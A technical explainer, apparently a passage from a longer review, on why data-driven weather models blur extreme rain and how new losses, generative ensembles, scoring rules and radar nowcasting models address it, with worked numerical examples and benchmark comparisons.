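The forecast with the lowest average squared error predicts an amount of rain that never occurs. It also stays below a 30 mm warning threshold, even though the chance of exceeding that threshold is 50 percent. The effect is stronger for rarer events. With a 10 percent chance of 40 mm and a 90 percent chance of no rain, the best forecast by this measure is 4 mm.

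Absolute error has a similar problem, because the forecast that minimises it is the median. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40 mm and a 70 percent chance of no rain, the median is 0 mm, so the forecast shows no rain. Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error.

### The double penalty

Errors in a storm's position make the problem worse. Suppose 40 mm of rain falls in grid cell B and none in the neighbouring cell A:

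| Forecast | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm in A, none in B | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| No rain | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 mm in each cell | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The sharp forecast incurs a double penalty, once for predicting rain in A that did not fall and once for missing the rain in B. It scores worst of the three, although it is the only one that would have alerted forecasters to a 40 mm storm in the area.

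The best forecast becomes flatter as the storm's position becomes less certain. If the 40 mm storm could strike any of ten cells with equal probability, forecasting 4 mm in all ten gives the lowest expected error. Its summed squared error is 1,440, compared with 1,600 for forecasting no rain and an average of 2,880 for forecasting 40 mm in one cell.

Training on average error weakens small features most. For a wave-shaped feature of amplitude A, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the mean squared error of a displaced forecast as A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as an angle and 360° is one wavelength. Omitting the wave gives an error of A²/2. Forecasting the wave at full amplitude therefore gives a lower error than omitting it only if the displacement is less than 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength. That limit is about 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long,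 but only 33 km for a feature with a wavelength of 200 km.

### Why the blur grows with lead time

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much smoothing squared error rewards. Suppose the real variations at some scale have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast variations have a standard deviation of σ, and the two have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error is

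σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.9 on the first day and 0.5 on the fifth, the best-scoring forecast shows 90 percent of the real variation at first and only 50 percent later. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the correlation falls with lead time, and it falls fastest at small scales. When Subich and colleagues tracked the training of a coarse version of GraphCast, they found that the strength of its 400 km temperature patterns closely followed this correlation.

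*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) measured the blur in Pangu-Weather by calculating how much energy its forecasts contained at each wavelength. The energy in forecasts from the physics-based IFS hardly changed with lead time. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart, and most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours. Vertical air motion, which produces much heavy rain, was about 40 percent weaker over the oceans than in physics-based forecasts on a similar grid. That comparison covered only a few days in September 2023.

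Forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri made five and a half days ahead show the effect on a single storm. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the IFS predicted 957 hPa, while the observed value was 944 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Both underestimated the storm's strength, but Pangu-Weather's error was more than three times as large.

The conditional mean does not fully explain Pangu-Weather's behaviour. Bonavita compared its forecasts with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, which should show the same smoothing. At 12 to 24 hours, Pangu-Weather had already lost fine detail that the ensemble mean retained. At five days, it had more energy than the ensemble mean in large weather systems. The early loss fits Subich and colleagues' finding that networks learn to smooth small features faster than they learn to predict them.

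*PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lost fine-scale energy by days 5 and 10, while FuXi, another data-driven model, had too much, possibly because of artificial noise. HRES and NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale flow and learns the rest, remained stable.

### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues kept GraphCast as a single-forecast model and changed only what they trained it to minimise. The squared error at one scale can be written as

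(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first term penalises variations of the wrong strength and the second penalises poor correlation. A network can reduce the second term by making σ smaller. The team replaced σ in that term with the larger of σ² and 1, so reducing σ below 1 no longer lowers it. At a correlation of 0.5, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ordinary squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

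In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast lost a quarter of its energy at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The team trained it further with the new loss, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, and put the retrained model's effective resolution at 160 km. That figure uses a different criterion, the point where the model starts to produce too much fine-scale variation. The retrained model's tropical cyclones no longer weakened with lead time relative to ECMWF's analyses, and its errors in cyclone position did not change.

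A sharp single forecast can still put the storm in the wrong place, and it does not give the chance of a storm in either cell.

### Networks that sample many outcomes

A generative network takes the current weather and some random numbers, and produces one possible forecast. Different random numbers give different forecasts, which together form an ensemble. In the rain example, a well-trained network would give 0 mm in about half of its forecasts and 40 mm in the other half. The average is still about 20 mm, but the 40 mm forecasts cross the warning threshold.

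Adversarial training uses two networks. The discriminator learns to distinguish forecast maps from real observations, and the generator learns to produce forecasts that make this harder. A blurred map is easy to identify as a forecast, so the generator has to produce realistic detail, which made the method attractive for radar rain forecasts. However, training can be unstable, and the generator may produce only a few convincing outcomes and omit the rest, including rare ones.

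Diffusion training adds random noise to a real future state and trains a network to remove it, given the current weather. To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The loss is usually still squared error, so at each step the network estimates a mean, but only of the outcomes compatible with the noisy value. Suppose that value is 30 mm and the true amount is equally likely to be 0 or 40 mm. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100 mm, the value gives almost no information about which amount is true, and the best estimate is 20.4 mm. At 20 mm of noise the estimate is 29.2 mm, and at 5 mm it is 40.0 mm. As the noise falls, the estimate moves from an average of the two outcomes to one of them, and a different random start can lead to 0 mm instead.

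In the simplest version of flow matching, the training program draws a straight line from a random noise map to a real future state, picks a point on the line and trains the network to predict the velocity along it. To make a forecast, the program starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocities in small steps. Many lines cross near the start, where the network predicts their average direction, but the paths later separate and end at different outcomes.

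### Training on a proper scoring rule

Developers can also train a network directly on a score for probability forecasts. Such a score is a proper scoring rule if forecasting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is proper. For example, if the true chance of rain is 50 percent, a forecast of 50 percent has an expected score of 0.25, while a forecast of 80 percent has an expected score of 0.34.

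The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and it can also be written as

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower is better, and for a single-valued forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

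If a two-member ensemble predicts 0 and 40 mm of rain and 40 mm falls, the members miss by 40 and 0 mm, so the first term of the CRPS is 20 mm, the average miss. The four possible pairs of draws differ by 0, 40, 40 and 0 mm, an average of 20 mm, and the second term is half of that, 10 mm. The CRPS is therefore 20 − 10 = 10 mm, and it would also be 10 mm if the day stayed dry. An ensemble with both members at 20 mm would score 20 mm in either case. A lower CRPS is better, so using it as the training loss favours predicting the two distinct outcomes over predicting their mean.

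Lang, Alexe and colleagues (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024) trained a version of ECMWF's data-driven model this way. They ran two or four copies of the network from the same starting weather with different random numbers, and scored the small ensemble against the analysis. The formula above gives small ensembles too poor a score, because it also pairs each member with itself, which understates the spread. A "fair" version leaves out those pairs, but if one of two members matches the outcome exactly, the score is zero whatever value the other takes. The team therefore used a mixture of 95 percent fair and 5 percent ordinary CRPS. The forecasts showed no visible blurring after ten days, whereas those of the AIFS version trained on squared error had lost small-scale detail.

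CRPS training also has a weakness, because it scores each place separately and ignores how rainfall in different places combines. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm on either cell A or cell B. An ensemble with one member for each possibility gets the same CRPS as an ensemble in which one member has 40 mm in both cells and the other has none. For a river that drains both cells, the second ensemble is badly wrong, since it forecasts a total of either 80 mm or nothing when the total will be 40 mm. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a term that compares the energy at each wavelength.

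They also trained three versions of the same basic network, one with diffusion, one with CRPS, and one with stochastic interpolants, a method closely related to flow matching. All three beat ECMWF's ensemble on most variables in forecasts from 28 dates in 2020. The interpolant version did best against GenCast, an existing diffusion model, over the first week. The clearest difference was in speed. A six-hour step took 88 seconds with diffusion and 94 with interpolants, but only 3.3 with the CRPS version, which needs a single pass through the network.

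The methods can also be combined. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) trained diffusion models with a proper scoring rule and compared them with models trained with plain CRPS, using two network designs. The combination had a lower CRPS for 94 percent of variable and lead-time pairs with one design and 82 percent with the other, though some of the differences were tiny.

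Generative networks can correct physics-based forecasts too. In *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026), a generative network reduced the CRPS of a physics-based ensemble by 22 percent for precipitation and 26 percent for temperature, with ensembles of equal size. Part of the temperature gain came from correcting bias, which a much simpler method could also have done.

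### Scoring the extreme part of a forecast

The CRPS covers all amounts, so ordinary weather can dominate it. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only differences above a chosen threshold t. It replaces every forecast value and outcome below t with t itself, then applies the same formula:

threshold-weighted CRPS = E|max(X, t) − max(y, t)| − ½ E|max(X, t) − max(X′, t)|

With a threshold of 30 mm, the ensemble of 0 and 40 mm becomes 30 and 40. If 40 mm falls, the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm. If the day is dry, the outcome becomes 30 mm and the score is again 2.5 mm. These are the averages when both outcomes are equally likely:

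| Two-member forecast | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS (30 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 40 mm | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 and 20 mm | 20 | 5 |
| 40 and 40 mm | 20 | 5 |

The threshold-weighted score avoids the forecaster's dilemma because it includes the dry days, so false alarms worsen the score of a forecast that always predicts 40 mm.

### Comparing a trained mean with a physical simulation

HRES simulated one possible course of the weather, while a network trained on squared error estimates the mean of many. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing them confuses the type of forecast with its quality. In the rain example, suppose a physics-based model produces either 0 or 40 mm at random, and a trained network always gives 20 mm. Neither has any information about which outcome will occur. The network has the lower RMSE (20 mm, compared with 28 mm), but the physics-based model predicts half of the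 40 mm days and the network predicts none, so which one ranks higher depends on the score the evaluator chooses.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, used simulated data to compare several forecasts made from the same information, including the mean and the 90th percentile of the possible outcomes. The mean had a lower RMSE (7.58, against 12.46 for the 90th percentile), but the 90th percentile did better on a score designed for that part of the distribution.

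To solve this, they convert each single-valued forecast into a probability distribution before scoring it. The conversion uses the outcomes that followed the model's lower and higher forecasts, and requires only that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. The CRPS of the result, which they call the potential CRPS, was 3.52 for both forecasts. They then applied the method to real forecasts for 2020, using the same ECMWF analyses to start the forecasts and to verify them. GraphCast beat HRES on pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested, from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature.

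Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the threshold-weighted CRPS in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This is good evidence that blurred forecasts still contain information about extremes, but the grid points were 1.5 degrees apart (about 165 km at the equator), too far apart to represent local cloudbursts. The team also used the same outcomes to make the conversion and to score it. A forecaster who has only the raw output still sees 20 mm.

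Comparing a generative ensemble with a physics-based one requires no such conversion, because both give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues make this comparison for heat, using GenCast and FGN, which was trained on CRPS. They caution that models with good scores may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate.

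## Forecasting rain over the next few hours from radar

Blurring is a particular problem in nowcasting because the danger often comes from a storm core only a few kilometres wide. Nowcasts rely mainly on weather radar, which sends out microwave pulses and measures how strongly raindrops and hail reflect them. National networks combine these measurements into maps, often on a 1 km grid and updated every five minutes.

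Forecasters give the strength of an echo in dBZ, a logarithmic unit. For Italian radar, *IRENE* (Camilletti, Franch and colleagues, 2026) converts it to a rain rate R in mm per hour with the formula dBZ = 10 × log₁₀(200 × R^1.6). This gives about 6 mm an hour at 35 dBZ, 12 at 40 dBZ and 100 at 55 dBZ, though echoes as strong as 55 dBZ may come from hail.

### Why physics-based models start badly

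A physics-based model needs a complete starting state, and radar supplies only part of one because it detects rain and hail but not the moisture that feeds a storm. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, add that the mix of drops and ice particles inside a thunderstorm is too complex to determine in full, so even models with kilometre-scale grids simplify it. Storms in these models typically take tens of minutes to develop after the forecast begins (a delay known as spin-up), while a real storm cell can grow or die in 15 minutes.

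Physics-based forecasts also arrive late. The Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), an American ensemble for severe storms, takes more than 15 minutes to process new observations and produce a forecast. HRRR, a US regional model with a 3 km grid, takes about an hour, according to *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025). ECMWF's global HRES took so long that a forecast of rain for the next hour had to come, at best, from hour seven of an earlier run.

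### Moving the latest echoes

The traditional alternative is to measure how the echoes have been moving and keep them moving. Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting*, write the change in a radar map R as

∂R/∂t + v · ∇R = s

where v is the velocity of the echoes and s is their growth or decay. Simple extrapolation sets s to zero, so the rain changes place but not strength.

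Optical flow estimates v from successive maps. In one dimension, with s = 0, the equation gives v = −(∂R/∂t) / (∂R/∂x). Suppose rain is approaching a town from the west and its rate falls by 2 mm an hour with each kilometre eastward. If the rate in the town rises by 10 mm an hour in five minutes, the rain has moved 5 km, or 60 km an hour. The forecast for the town in half an hour is then the current rain rate 30 km to the west. On a real map the velocity has two components, which one equation cannot determine, so the widely used Lucas-Kanade method fits a single velocity to many neighbouring points.

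The standard ensemble version is STEPS. The UK Met Office and MeteoSwiss run it operationally, and researchers usually run it through the open-source library pysteps. STEPS separates each map into layers, from broad rain areas down to small showers, and lets each layer change at its own rate. It adds random variations to the rain and the velocity so that each ensemble member develops differently.

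Optical flow can be hard for learned models to beat. In a test in *FusionCast* (2026), it scored a critical success index (CSI) of 0.68 for light rain ten minutes ahead, compared with 0.60 for ConvLSTM, an early learned model. Two hours ahead, both scored 0.34. The networks were trained on only three months of data, so the test may understate their skill.

Extrapolation fails when s is not zero. If a storm doubles in strength on its way to the town, the forecast is half of what falls, and if the storm dies out on the way, the forecast is a false alarm. Extrapolation also misses storms that have not formed yet, because they have no radar echo to move. Growth can also distort the velocity estimate, because rain that strengthens in place raises the rate in the town just as approaching rain does. *Do Echo Top Heights Improve Deep Learning Nowcasts?* (2025) identifies convective rain as the case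 where the assumption of slow change may fail.

Camilletti and colleagues tested STEPS on Italian data using an ensemble of ten forecasts. If the ensemble were reliable, the observed rain would exceed all ten forecasts about 9 percent of the time. In forecasts two hours ahead, it did so about 15 percent of the time, because STEPS increasingly underpredicted the most intense rain as it forecast further ahead. Its maps also developed blank areas with straight edges, where the rain would have had to come from outside the region.

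### From ConvLSTM to MetNet

The machine-learning models from 2015 to 2023 each addressed part of this problem. Newer models have mostly replaced them, but researchers still use them for comparison.

Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced ConvLSTM in 2015, in *Convolutional LSTM Network*. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries an internal memory from one time step to the next. In ConvLSTM the memory is itself a map, and convolutions update each point from its surroundings, so the network can learn that an echo on one side of a point will soon reach it. IRENE uses a simpler relative, whose update is

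new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

At every point, the network calculates a candidate value for the memory and a weight z between 0 and 1. The new memory is an average of the old memory and the candidate, with weights 1 − z and z. If the old memory is 10, the candidate is 20 and z is 0.2, the new memory is 12. ConvLSTM could in principle learn how storms grow and decay, but it produced a single forecast and was trained on errors at individual points, so the storms in its forecasts became more blurred at longer lead times.

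*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) introduced DGMR, which uses adversarial training to keep forecast storms sharp. Its generator takes four British radar maps covering 20 minutes, together with random numbers, and produces 18 maps for the next 90 minutes. One discriminator checks individual maps for unrealistic spatial detail, and another checks the sequence for unrealistic movement, such as showers that jump or flicker. Another loss term keeps the average of several forecasts close to the observed rain, because a realistic forecast can still be inaccurate.

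More than 50 Met Office forecasters then compared DGMR with two competing methods without knowing which method produced each forecast. They ranked DGMR first for accuracy and usefulness in 89 percent of cases. The ranking shows which forecasts the experts preferred, but it does not give a hit rate or a false-alarm ratio.

*Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that extended the forecast to three hours. Its first network predicts both velocity and the change in intensity, s, which extrapolation leaves out. A generative network then uses this forecast to add fine detail. In a test with 62 Chinese meteorologists, NowcastNet ranked first in 71 percent of cases.

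Google's MetNet, from 2020, added satellite images to the radar maps. It forecast up to eight hours ahead, and a 2022 successor reached 12 hours. At each point, MetNet gives a probability for each range of rain rates. A town might have a 60 percent chance of no rain, 30 percent of light rain and 10 percent of heavy rain. This shows the chance of heavy rain, but it does not give one coherent storm that a flood model could use as input.

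### One-hour forecasts on a shared benchmark

Recent models mostly use diffusion or flow matching instead of adversarial training. Perrone Ribeiro and Faganeli Pucer (2025) used flow matching in *FlowCast* to predict the next hour of radar from the previous 65 minutes, and tested the model on Slovenian radar and on SEVIR, a public collection of American storms. SEVIR maps show the total liquid water above each point on a scale from 0 to 255, and the usual threshold for extreme rain is 219.

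Above that threshold, FlowCast's CSI was 0.202, against 0.195 for CasCast, a diffusion model, and 0.137 for SimVP, which gives a single forecast. FlowCast's false-alarm ratio was 0.48, lower than CasCast's 0.57 but higher than SimVP's 0.40. On Slovenian radar at 39 dBZ, FlowCast's CSI was 0.183 and SimVP's was 0.162. These scores are averages over the whole hour. For the last map alone, FlowCast's CSI fell to 0.057 on SEVIR and 0.073 in Slovenia, so even the best model in the test had little skill at predicting the location of extreme rain to within a kilometre an hour ahead.

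With the same network design, flow matching produced an eight-member ensemble in 24 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for 100-step diffusion, and had a lower CRPS (0.0168 against 0.0208).

Two other models report large gains in extreme rain on SEVIR. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StormDiT*, adapted a general video-generation model to radar. Ling, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSay*, first have a vision-language model write a short description of how the storm will develop, then use it to guide the generated maps. All the ensemble members share the early steps, which reduces the cost of eight forecasts to that of about five. The scores from the three papers are not comparable, however, because the same older models score differently in each:

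| CSI above level 219 on SEVIR | FlowCast's test | StormDiT's test | ForeSay's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthformer | 0.109 | 0.025 | – |
| SimVP | 0.137 | 0.052 | – |
| DiffCast | – | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| AlphaPre | – | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| The new model | 0.202 | 0.130 | 0.146 |

Only scores within the same column can be safely compared, because the tests process the data differently. For example, ForeSay's test uses maps of 128 × 128 points, while FlowCast's uses 384 × 384. FlowCast has the highest score, but that is only about 1.5 times SimVP's, while StormDiT's score is 2.5 times SimVP's.

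To save computation, many of these models compress each radar map, forecast in the compressed form and then expand the result. The compression loses detail, and an ordinary decoder produces only one version of the lost detail. The model in *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) generates several versions, which differ little in light rain and more in extreme rain. The paper reports the best CRPS so far on SEVIR, but describes the model's ability to place rain correctly only as competitive.

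### Forecasts out to six hours

Between two and six hours ahead, extrapolation has lost most of its skill. StormDiT forecasts maps at six-minute intervals up to six hours ahead, and Sun and colleagues tested it on 2,624 heavy-rain sequences from China in 2025. The CSI at 35 dBZ stays near 0.2 throughout according to the abstract, but only above 0.1 according to the results section. Sun and colleagues did not compare the six-hour forecasts with any others, even extrapolation, so the test doesn't show how much StormDiT improves on existing methods.

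Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, offer a stronger test. They trained Microsoft's six-hour model on radar from the United States, Europe and China and compared it with pysteps, SimVPv2 and a version of NowcastNet retrained for six hours. They tested the models on 4,000 later sequences from each region, using rainfall thresholds of 16, 32 and 64 mm an hour. They calculated CSI over neighbourhoods 10 km wide, which tolerates small errors in position.

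MW-Nowcast had the highest CSI at every lead time and threshold in all three regions. At 64 mm an hour, its competitors' CSI was close to zero after about three hours. MW-Nowcast took another 2.3 to 3 hours or more to fall to the skill NowcastNet had at three hours. The claim that it doubles the warning time for the most intense rain is based on this difference.

The two six-hour models take opposite approaches to dividing the task. MW-Nowcast predicts one shared development of the storm system, then generates local differences for each ensemble member. Sun and colleagues argue against this division because movement and growth depend on each other. For example, rain-cooled air spreading out from one storm can lift the air ahead of it and trigger the next. As evidence, they cite three-hour forecasts on SEVIR, where StormDiT beat DiffCast, which also divides the task this way. But DiffCast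 was at a disadvantage because it had to feed its own output back in to reach three hours.

Wang and colleagues tested the division more directly by removing the shared forecast from their model, MW-Nowcast. Its skill for heavy rain at long lead times fell, and it also fell when they trained the two parts one after the other instead of together. This is good evidence that a shared forecast helps MW-Nowcast, but not that it would help StormDiT. Nobody has compared the two models on the same storms.

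### DGMR on Italian radar

Radar networks differ in equipment, processing and terrain, so a model may do worse on a network it was not trained on. Camilletti and colleagues tested this by running DGMR, which was trained on British radar, on Italian data without retraining it. They compared it with STEPS and their own model, IRENE, which they trained on Italian radar with a CRPS loss.

Five minutes ahead, the mean absolute error of DGMR's ensemble average was 0.58 mm an hour, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for the other models. Its forecast rain faded after about 40 minutes, and beyond about 85 minutes it had the lowest absolute error. This low error came from the fading rather than better prediction of the rain, because misplaced rain counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it fell, and a weak, smooth forecast avoids this double penalty. DGMR had the worst continuous ranked probability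 score (CRPS) of the models throughout its 90-minute forecast. Its ensemble members were also too alike, and the observed rain fell outside the range of all ten about 34 to 40 percent of the time, compared with the 18 percent expected from a reliable ensemble.

Camilletti and colleagues caution that they did not retrain DGMR, so the result measures how well the released model transfers rather than how good its design is. DGMR also received only 20 minutes of radar data, while the others received 30. The test cannot separate the effect of a new radar network from that of a new climate and higher mountains. It does show that a service should test a foreign model on local radar before adopting it. STEPS has an advantage here because it needs no training and estimates the rain's motion from the latest radar maps for each forecast.

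For forecasts two hours ahead, IRENE's CRPS was 0.548 mm an hour, and STEPS's was 17 percent higher. The team has not yet scored IRENE on heavy-rain thresholds or on total rainfall over time, which matters more for flooding than the rate at one moment.

### When physics-based models catch up

Most nowcasting papers compare learned models only with extrapolation and with each other. Pathak and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, made one of the few detailed comparisons with a physics-based model designed for thunderstorms, the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS). Their model, StormScope, learns from radar, satellite images and lightning, and does not use a physics-based model in training or to start a forecast. They compared it with all 929 quality-controlled WoFS forecasts from March to August 2025. They also corrected WoFS for bias, which improved its scores.

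For echoes of at least 40 dBZ, scored within neighbourhoods 33 km wide, the results were:

| Lead time | Hit rate, StormScope | Hit rate, WoFS | False-alarm ratio, StormScope | False-alarm ratio, WoFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 47% | 25% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 64% | 40% | 35% | 52% |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 34% | 47% | 55% |

StormScope detected more storms and raised fewer false alarms, so its lead does not come from simply forecasting more rain. At 55 dBZ, which indicates very heavy rain or hail, its CSI was 2.9 times that of WoFS after 30 minutes and 2.1 times after an hour. After two hours it was only 16 percent higher, and by three hours WoFS was slightly ahead, although neither model had much skill left. At 40 dBZ StormScope still led at three hours, though by a narrower margin.

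StormScope also did better on storms that formed after the forecast began, if they reached 45 dBZ within about 20 minutes. Pathak and colleagues attribute this partly to satellite images, which show clouds growing before they produce strong radar echoes. The skill of both models fell sharply for storms that formed later.

Agrawal and colleagues found a much later crossover for Global MetNet, Google's successor to MetNet. They tested it from June 2023 to May 2024 and accounted for the delay before each physics-based forecast becomes available. Measured by CSI against US radar, Global MetNet beat HRRR at every rain rate for all 12 hours. Because CSI at single points exposes HRRR to the double penalty, they also used the fractions skill score, which compares the forecast and observed proportions of rainy points in a neighbourhood. On that score, HRRR matched Global MetNet by about hour 12 at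 fine scales and was ahead in neighbourhoods 1 degree wide.

The two crossovers differ partly because the learned models have different inputs. StormScope uses only observations, which become less useful within hours. Global MetNet also uses forecasts from HRES, which makes it a hybrid model, so some of its skill at longer lead times comes from a physics-based model. The tests also cover different weather, since the StormScope comparison includes only days that meteorologists selected for their severe-storm potential.

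For severe thunderstorms, the best evidence puts the crossover for the strongest echoes at around three hours. The main advance claimed for MW-Nowcast and StormDiT is also for strong echoes at about that lead time, but neither has been compared with a physics-based model there. Wang and colleagues show that skill in forecasting heavy rain can last longer than in earlier radar-only models, but they don't show that a forecaster with access to HRRR or WoFS would gain three hours of warning.

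### Test sets with too much rain

Heavy rain is rare, so developers often select rainy cases for training and testing. DGMR, NowcastNet, SEVIR, IRENE and MW-Nowcast all involve some selection of this kind. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) shows that such selection can reverse the conclusion about whether a model performs well, which is a form of the forecaster's dilemma.

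Suppose rain follows a certain radar pattern in 20 of 100 cases. If the developers keep every wet case but only a tenth of the dry ones, 20 wet and 8 dry cases remain, and rain follows the pattern in 71 percent of them. Testing on these cases would make a forecast of 71 percent look right and the correct forecast of 20 percent look much too low. A network trained on the same selection would tend to learn the 71 percent, and the test would not reveal the error.

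Metzl and colleagues measured the effect with a diffusion model that predicts German radar echoes from satellite images, up to 30 minutes ahead. They scored the same model on a rain-rich test set and on a random sample of May to October weather. The frequency bias is the forecast area of rain divided by the observed area, so 1 is ideal:

| Threshold | Frequency bias, rain-rich test | Frequency bias, random test |
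|---|---|---|
| 10 dBZ | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 30 dBZ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 38 dBZ | 0.23 | 0.69 |

On the rain-rich set, the model seems to forecast too little light rain, but in ordinary use it forecasts 54 percent too much. A developer who trusted the rain-rich result would increase the light rain in the forecasts and make the error worse. The same model's CSI at 10 dBZ is also nearly twice as high on the rain-rich set, at 0.36 compared with 0.20 in ordinary use.

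The effect on training was smaller. A second model, trained on a random sample, still forecast 38 percent too much light rain, and its CSI at 30 dBZ was lower than the first model's (0.023 against 0.036). Metzl and colleagues therefore accept rain-rich training as a reasonable trade-off but want tests to reflect real conditions. Developers can correct a selectively sampled test set by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of selection. With those weights, the rain-rich test set gave a frequency bias of 1.540 at 10 dBZ, almost identical to the random sample's 1.541. This correction is impossible for SEVIR because its developers chose events without known selection probabilities.

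The finding also limits what IRENE's test shows about calibration. IRENE's ensemble matched the observed frequencies well, but Camilletti and colleagues selected both the training and test cases for rain. StormScope's test is less vulnerable because the meteorologists chose the days for their storm potential rather than for the storms that followed.

### What realistic detail does not prove

Generative models produce maps that look like radar, and papers often support this claim with a power spectrum, which measures how much the rainfall varies at each spatial scale. The spectrum doesn't depend on where the storms are, so moving every storm in a forecast 50 km north would leave it unchanged, even though warnings based on that forecast would go to the wrong towns.

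Camilletti and colleagues tested whether sharper forecasts are more useful by adding adversarial training to IRENE. After two hours, the original version had lost about 94 percent of the observed variation at scales of 16 km. The adversarial version restored this variation, but produced about ten times too much at 4 km. In a storm over the Ligurian Sea, it replaced the solid core of heavy rain with scattered intense specks. The sharper maps looked more realistic but did not give better probabilities at individual points, as the CRPS hardly changed (0.549 against 0.548).

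Pathak and colleagues found a similar fault in NowcastNet, which broke heavy rain into fragments in its forecasts of several severe storms. NowcastNet still scored slightly better than StormScope on neighbourhood CSI for all but the heaviest rain, although StormScope's ensemble probabilities were better at every threshold. A model can therefore score better on overlap and still misrepresent the structure that forecasters use to recognise a dangerous storm.

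Forecasters can judge that structure, so their evaluations are a useful addition to scores. In a five-week trial at a US government testbed in 2026, forecasters gave StormScope a median score of 8 out of 10 across 111 evaluations and clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, a model trained to imitate WoFS. The trial did not compare StormScope directly with WoFS. Meteorologists also preferred the model in *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025) to its competitors. These trials are closer to real use than a benchmark is, but they did not measure whether warnings became earlier or more accurate.

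### Where radar is missing

Dense radar networks cover North America, Europe and parts of East Asia, but much of Africa, South America and the oceans has little or no coverage. Global MetNet instead uses geostationary satellites, which observe clouds almost everywhere. Much of the measured rainfall used to train it comes from a radar on an orbiting satellite, which passes over a given place only about every two and a half days.

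Agrawal and colleagues report that Global MetNet's CSI in the tropics matched or exceeded HRES's CSI in the middle latitudes for most lead times and rain rates. Worldwide, its CSI for drizzle one hour ahead was about 0.18 higher than that of HRES. At 25 mm an hour, HRES detected almost no rain, while Global MetNet retained some skill but forecast heavy rain too often. The team chose probability thresholds to maximise CSI, and says different thresholds would reduce this over-forecasting with little loss of CSI. Google Search already shows these forecasts to millions of users.

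Adding ground radar to the inputs improved forecasts only in regions that had it, so better radar in Europe or the United States does not improve forecasts for a town in central Africa. Satellites are a poor substitute for radar in locating the heaviest rain because they mostly observe cloud tops. In Metzl and colleagues' German test, the satellite-based model reached a CSI of only 0.036 at 30 dBZ within the first half hour, on a 1 km grid.

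## Global weather models learned from past weather

Radar and satellite images lose most of their value within hours, partly because the air that will bring next week's weather is still far away. A weather system moving at 40 km an hour covers 4,800 km in five days. A five-day forecast therefore needs the state of the atmosphere over much of the globe and at many heights, which global data-driven models take from an analysis.

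### One GraphCast forecast, step by step

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), for example, trains a network to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. The earlier state shows which way the weather is changing. Adding a third state helped too little to justify the extra memory.

Each state covers 721 × 1,440 grid points spaced 0.25 degrees apart (about 28 km at the equator). Every point has five surface variables, including rain and temperature, and six variables at each of 37 pressure levels, including wind, temperature and humidity. The total is 227 values per point, or about 236 million for the globe. The network also receives inputs that don't need to be forecast, such as the season, time of day, incoming sunlight and ground height.

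The points of a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so the first part of the network, the encoder, transfers the data to a more even mesh. The team built this mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, by splitting every triangle into four, six times over. The resulting mesh has 40,962 nodes about 120 km apart. Each node holds a list of learned numbers that summarises an average of about 25 surrounding grid points.

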